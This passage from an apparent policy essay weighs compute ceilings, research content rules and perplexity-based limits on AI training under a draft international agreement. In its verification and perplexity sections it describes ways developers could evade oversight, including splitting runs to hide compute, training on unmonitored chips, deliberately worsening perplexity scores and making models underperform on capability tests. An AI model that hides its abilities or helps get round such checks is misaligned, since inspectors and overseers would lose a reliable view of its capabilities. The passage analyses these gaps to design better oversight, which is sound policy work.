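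The approved list of techniques and the rule on changes during training would be bigger problems for universities and open research. Officials would approve a set of small changes in advance, whereas Marin's developers start with a good recipe and change it when the measurements suggest a problem. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that they took this approach with their 32-billion-parameter model. Marin's own retrospective describes how the recipe from an 8-billion-parameter model mostly worked until the loss became unstable 70,000 to 80,000 steps into the run. Under the draft, an unforeseen fix would presumably need new approval while the chips sat idle.

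### Research that needs large models

A ceiling would prevent scaling studies from doing the run that tests their forecast. In a short post, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), Percy Liang of Marin says that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month before its 10^23 FLOP run finished, and that the final loss was lower. The post is cited here from a news digest. Other researchers can examine Marin's data and method, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

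Researchers who study training dynamics (how a model changes during training) need runs that are both large and long. A model with 32 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 52 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text that Olmo 3 32B learned from. The instability in Marin's larger model appeared much later than that, so under a ceiling at that level the team could have studied it only by reproducing it in a smaller model. Researchers could still analyse checkpoints that open projects have already published, but these would become less useful as companies changed their designs.

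Outside researchers also correct companies' explanations of their own results. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. People first credited its success to its contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than people had thought. Such experiments require training comparable models with and without the ingredient being tested, and a low ceiling would prevent this for models as large as the ones companies make claims about.

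Testing how a finished commercial model behaves takes much less compute. The usual obstacle is access to the model. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend outside audits and structured access, in which a company lets approved researchers examine a system under controlled conditions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, even if the law protects their academic freedom. A ceiling would legally prohibit some of the work that these groups may already lack the compute to do.

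### Can a ceiling spare universities and still slow methods?

The three example ceilings can be compared by what they would stop in universities and by how many past innovations in Barnett's catalogue they would have allowed, counting all the runs in each paper.

| Ceiling | Past innovations allowed | Academic work stopped | Open models in the earlier table stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 | Pre-training at around 1 billion parameters, larger tests of new methods | All |
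| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 | A few of the largest runs | All |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 | Almost none | Olmo 3 32B and both Apertus runs |

The highest ceiling would affect almost no universities and would have stopped none of the innovations. The lowest would have stopped half of them, but a typical academic group can use that much compute in nine days. The middle ceiling is the best compromise for universities, though it would end open training of whole models and would still have allowed two-thirds of the innovations.

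The limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft has the same problem. Most single projects would fit, since the 95th percentile in Chen's data is 38% of the limit. A university's shared cluster would often exceed it, because the draft counts chips in the same building together. Its example of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, mostly A100s. About 51 A100s match 16 H100s, so an average institution would exceed the limit with roughly 150 active users if it kept its chips in one building.

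That university would have 120 days to put its cluster in a declared facility. It would have to update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues expect some small clusters to move to larger data centres, with their owners connecting remotely. They don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. The change might be small for researchers who already log in to a shared machine.

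However, the limit would do little to slow work on new methods. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, and 14 of the 23 innovations with known hardware in Barnett's catalogue used the equivalent of eight H100s or fewer. Scher and colleagues mention that officials might have to lower the limit to eight. The 95th-percentile academic set-up would still fit under that limit, but reaching 10^22 FLOP would take only 15 days. Making it take three months would require a limit of about 1.3 H100s, the speed of the median set-up, and about half of the papers in Chen's 2025 data would exceed that. No limit would cleanly separate companies from universities, because both begin testing ideas with small runs.

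### Would a ceiling narrow the gap with industry?

Companies would have to change their habits more than universities would. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would remove much of the advantage companies get from running bigger experiments.

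Chen and colleagues' results suggest that universities could compete under such a rule. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing power but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. But they don't claim that the relationship is causal, and citations are a weak guide to which methods end up in frontier models.

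The ceiling would limit the size of experiments but not their number. A group with four A100s could complete about four experiments of 10^22 FLOP a year, while OpenAI's research budget for 2024 could have paid for about 200,000 of them. A company could also use the results of its past large runs to interpret its small ones.

The gap between universities and companies might even widen if the agreement left commercial training alone. A company could train a product with 10^26 FLOP and learn from the result, while it would be illegal for a university to train a much smaller model to learn the same thing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. A ceiling on research alone would leave that cycle intact. Capping commercial training too would probably narrow the gap in new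 work, although companies would keep their existing checkpoints. Any permit system would favour large organisations, because an application takes about as much work for five researchers as for a company with a legal department.

### Exemptions for safety and academic research

Governments could reduce the harm by exempting some research. Besiroglu and colleagues, who were not writing about a ceiling, propose publicly funded compute for work that industry is likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety and models for neglected diseases. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto an exemption for a safety evaluation, so a Swiss team might need the consent of two foreign governments for its study.

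An exemption for universities would be simple to write and easy to exploit. Collaborations between companies and universities produced about 20% of large models after 2012, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Among papers in Hao's sample that named a type of funder, 29% had corporate funding. A company could give a partner university the chips for an experiment that the company couldn't legally run itself. Even without such an arrangement, companies could use the results that academics publish. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often developed ideas that others later scaled up.

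An exemption for safety research has another problem, because people may learn more from an experiment than it was designed to test. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing dangerous biology from the training text makes a model safer. It trains two models with 10^23 FLOP each, one on the full text and one on the filtered text. Comparing them shows whether filtering makes the model safer, but also how it affects general ability, which is useful to anyone who wants to train a better model. Officials could withhold such results, but then outside researchers couldn't check the safety claim.

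A fixed allowance on public machines would at least limit how much research was exempt from the ceiling. Jean Zay's H100 section can provide up to 12.75 million GPU-hours a year. If the government reserved 10% for exempt experiments, researchers could do about two runs a year on the scale of Lucie 7B, and the machine's staff would know what each job was for. The allowance would be much too small to train Apertus, which took about 6 million GPU-hours. Universities in countries without such a machine would need access to someone else's.

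## Could a compute ceiling replace rules about the content of research?

Exemptions for safety research bring back the judgements about subject matter that a ceiling is meant to avoid. A ceiling without exemptions would avoid them, but it would also leave alone much of the research that makes AI models more capable. Under any of the three example ceilings, researchers could still do the following:

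- Tune settings on small models and apply them to large ones.
- Develop optimizers, model designs and data mixtures in runs below the limit.
- Run any number of permitted experiments, with AI agents doing most of the work.
- Fine-tune models that already exist, if inspectors count only new compute.
- Improve prompts and the programs that let a model use tools, which involves no training.
- Write faster software for the same calculations.
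- Test ways to split training among distant sites, which takes many chips but few operations.
- Design better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.
- Work on paper, or look for approaches to AI that need little compute.

Better chips make other limits harder to enforce, even though they don't improve a model by themselves. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes an illegal data centre easier to hide.

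Governments could close some of these gaps by adding content rules or a total research budget to the ceiling. They could also limit the measured results of training instead of the compute.

| Design | What it stops | What it wrongly catches | What inspectors can check | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling alone | Single large experiments | Large runs on harmless subjects, outside tests of companies' claims | Runs at declared sites, if they know where each one starts and ends | Tighter if new ideas keep needing more compute, looser as methods and AI agents improve |
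| Ceiling with content rules | Also small experiments, theory and chip design | Research close to the forbidden subjects | Runs, and people through interviews and informants | Officials must keep revising the definitions but can add new kinds of method |
| Ceiling with a total research budget | Also very large numbers of small experiments | Institutions with many independent projects | Total chip use at declared sites, and the share that went to research | Looser, because each operation achieves more every year |
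| Limit on measured results | Models that pass a certain score, however developers made them | Models that do well on the test but pose little danger | The score, if inspectors have the model and a test it hasn't seen | Keeps pace with better training methods, but not with gains that the test misses |

### Checking a ceiling on each run

A ceiling is a single number, but to check compliance an inspector has to know where the chips are, what ran on them and which runs belong to the same experiment.

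Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to locate because of their size and electricity use, and companies often announce them. To find smaller ones, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments require owners to report their chips, search distributors' sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no such records. Governments may also refuse to let rivals into military sites.

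At a declared site, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, collect the operator's list of jobs and rerun some of them. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and the ceiling is 10^22 FLOP. In 30 days at full speed, the chips can perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for 260 legal experiments on about four chips each or one run at 260 times the limit. Both would use about the same amount of electricity, but their network traffic would differ because the single run needs constant communication among all 1,000 chips. MIRI's draft would let officials slow the connections between chips so that a site can run finished models but can't train large ones. Officials could use the same method to divide the site into groups of four chips.

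A developer might then pass a checkpoint from one run to the next, since even a slow connection can transfer a file of weights. But a group of four chips needs a month to perform 10^22 FLOP, so reaching 10^24 in 100 stages would take about eight years. Better ways to combine the work of separate groups would shorten this, which is one reason the draft restricts research on distributed training. The arrangement also slows honest researchers, who would need a month for an experiment that 1,000 connected chips could finish in three hours.

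At a site with normal connections, inspectors could check reports by repeating runs. An operator who split a run of 10^24 FLOP into 100 stages and reported each as a new run from random weights would make 99 false reports. Repeating any two stages from random weights would expose at least one false report. If the operator reported the checkpoints honestly, inspectors would see the whole chain but would still need a rule for adding up the compute used in its stages. Even with a complete log, inspectors couldn't tell whether the runs in a sweep address one question or many.

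A total research budget avoids that last problem, although inspectors would still have to separate research from work for customers.

None of this covers chips below the monitored size. Under the draft, owners don't have to declare 16 H100s, which can reach the middle ceiling of 10^22 FLOP in a week. A run that continued for a year would use about 50 times that much, and no inspector would see it. A typical academic group can reach the ceiling with its own chips, so to enforce it, officials would have to monitor hardware that many doctoral students use.

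Only the highest of the three example ceilings, 10^24 FLOP, fits the draft's hardware limit, because 16 H100s need two years to reach it. But that ceiling would have stopped none of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The two lower ceilings would have stopped some, but anyone with a small cluster could exceed them without being detected.

### The research article in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues think a limit on scale is not enough, because better methods, or an approach other than neural networks, could shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. Article VIII of their draft therefore restricts research itself.

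The article covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and training methods that work across scattered, unmonitored sites or help developers evade the compute thresholds. It also covers better manufacturing of AI chips and faster or more efficient chip designs. It sets no minimum amount of compute, so a method worked out on paper could count. Research on a specific use, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

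An international office called the Research Controls division would divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but governments would have to prevent banned work and couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. This wording is meant to cover projects split among countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third. The division could change the categories as the field developed.

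The list of approved methods for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP connects these rules to the compute thresholds. If inspectors find an unlisted method in such a run, they have evidence that someone has done restricted research, perhaps on unmonitored hardware. Inspectors can therefore use the list to detect work that began in small experiments, but only after a developer uses the result in a monitored run.

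Some improvements might get past the list because they don't look like new methods. For example, tuning the learning rate with muP only changes a number in an approved procedure. Training data is a larger gap, since better data contributed more than better recipes in Patel and Han's experiments. Officials would have to decide when a new mixture of text counts as a new method.

### Checking what researchers do

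Chip monitoring can't reveal research that uses few chips, so the draft relies on information from people. Each government would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or now work close to it, and would track where they work. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

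The leading group is small enough to interview. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors to six leading models and estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If each interview took an official one working day, including preparation, interviewing every attendee once a year would need about 300 officials. The cost would be modest, but interviews work only if people tell the truth or contradict one another.

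Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, provide confidential channels for reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would also rely on intelligence agencies and forbid governments to obstruct one another's monitoring. If credible information pointed to a hidden site, the agreement's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours.

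The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide on inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then depend on its own intelligence about the other. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but a few researchers using ordinary computers might go undetected.

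The agreement could also give researchers a reason to comply. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A similar programme could employ AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the agreement.

### Objections to content rules

Article VIII depends on matters of degree, such as whether a method "significantly" raises capability or "dramatically" reduces the compute needed, which researchers often can't know until they have done the work. For example, an official who read a proposal for DeepMind's Chinchilla study could easily have classified it as a measurement exercise, although its formula later saved developers a lot of compute.

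The AI Futures Project points out that regulators would also know far less about each project than the company running it. Frequent rulings from the Research Controls division would reduce the uncertainty, but they would give officials wide power over the field, and a project that was legal when it began could become illegal before it ended.

Rules about the content of research also raise problems of secrecy. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this default secrecy violates freedom of speech. A rule on AI methods would raise the same question for many more people. Honest researchers would also need a detailed list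 of banned methods to know what was prohibited, but that list would tell violators what to try.

Rules about the content of research would also burden work that needs no large computer. A professor could break them by teaching a banned method, and a student who found one by accident would have to report it instead of publishing it. A compute ceiling would leave people free to discuss, teach and publish whatever they like.

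Governments could reduce the burden by judging the content of experiments only above a certain size. If they ignored everything below 10^21 FLOP, many university projects would never need a decision. But the papers behind half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used less than that in total, so those innovations would also have escaped review. Officials would have fewer cases to judge, but they would miss the low-compute research that led Scher and colleagues to propose content rules.

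### Pachocki's limits on measured results

A limit on results applies to the trained model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they help competitors.

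OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in a scaling law. It is the average over many tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. Lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%. The test data is internal OpenAI code held out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

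Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with different scores. The third column gives a typical probability for each score.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
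| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The proposal also doesn't define the milestone or specify who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

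A limit on log-perplexity would catch gains in efficiency that a compute ceiling misses. Suppose a company lowers its log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 through better methods, without using more compute. If the scaling exponent is 0.05 and the loss floor is zero, the old methods would have needed about five times the compute to reach the same score. A compute ceiling would treat both runs the same, but a log-perplexity limit of 0.72 would stop the new one. The limit would apply whether the improvement came from a new optimizer, cleaner data or settings tuned by an AI agent, and inspectors wouldn't need to know which experiments had produced it.

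Developers can also estimate loss before a model is finished, which they can't reliably do for dangerous abilities. Loss falls during training, so a company could measure it at each checkpoint and stop before it falls too low. It could also forecast the final loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It is harder to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss, and Pachocki accepts that past ones weren't obvious in advance.

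### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity reflects only pre-training, so it doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress in reasoning.

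Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and Mint's *Explained* quotes three others from his post: perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, scores are hard to compare between companies, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 8% of the avoidable loss if that minimum were zero, but 23% if it were 0.5. A schedule that lowered the limit by equal steps could therefore permit increasingly large advances as models approached the minimum.

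Comparing companies is difficult partly because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the file into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. The second figure appears to be past the window where Pachocki expects new abilities, so a limit that didn't adjust for the difference in tokens would stop the second model and allow the first.

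Dividing the total by the size of the file in bytes removes this difference, and Microsoft has suggested that companies may need to report the measure that way. Microsoft has also published a score of 0.819 for the base version of its MAI-2 model, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. A rule for the whole industry would need a shared test that no company had trained on, and inspectors would need access to each base model.

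Companies could also try to get worse scores on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. For example, it might leave out text like the test and add similar material in post-training. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that a limit on pre-training alone isn't enough.

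A company might similarly make its model underperform on capability tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check for this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to see whether it has hidden abilities. Auditors might check perplexity results the same way, by briefly training the model on text like the test text and looking for unusually fast improvement.

Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on finished models doesn't restrict research. Companies would keep accumulating better methods below the limit, and he expects the slowdown to end suddenly if China stole them. He prefers caps on compute. The AI Futures Project proposes slowing research another way, by letting companies automate it only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would then have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, but not whether a particular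 idea is dangerous.

This objection is more serious if Pachocki is right that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He thinks many fundamental advances in pre-training could come in quick succession, starting as soon as 2027. Simple ideas can take little compute to test, as Muon did, so a per-experiment ceiling would do little to keep people or AI agents from finding them. A perplexity limit would only keep companies from using them in models that crossed the limit. A cap on total research compute would slow the search. A content rule could forbid the search, but interviews with staff would reveal less if AI agents were doing it.
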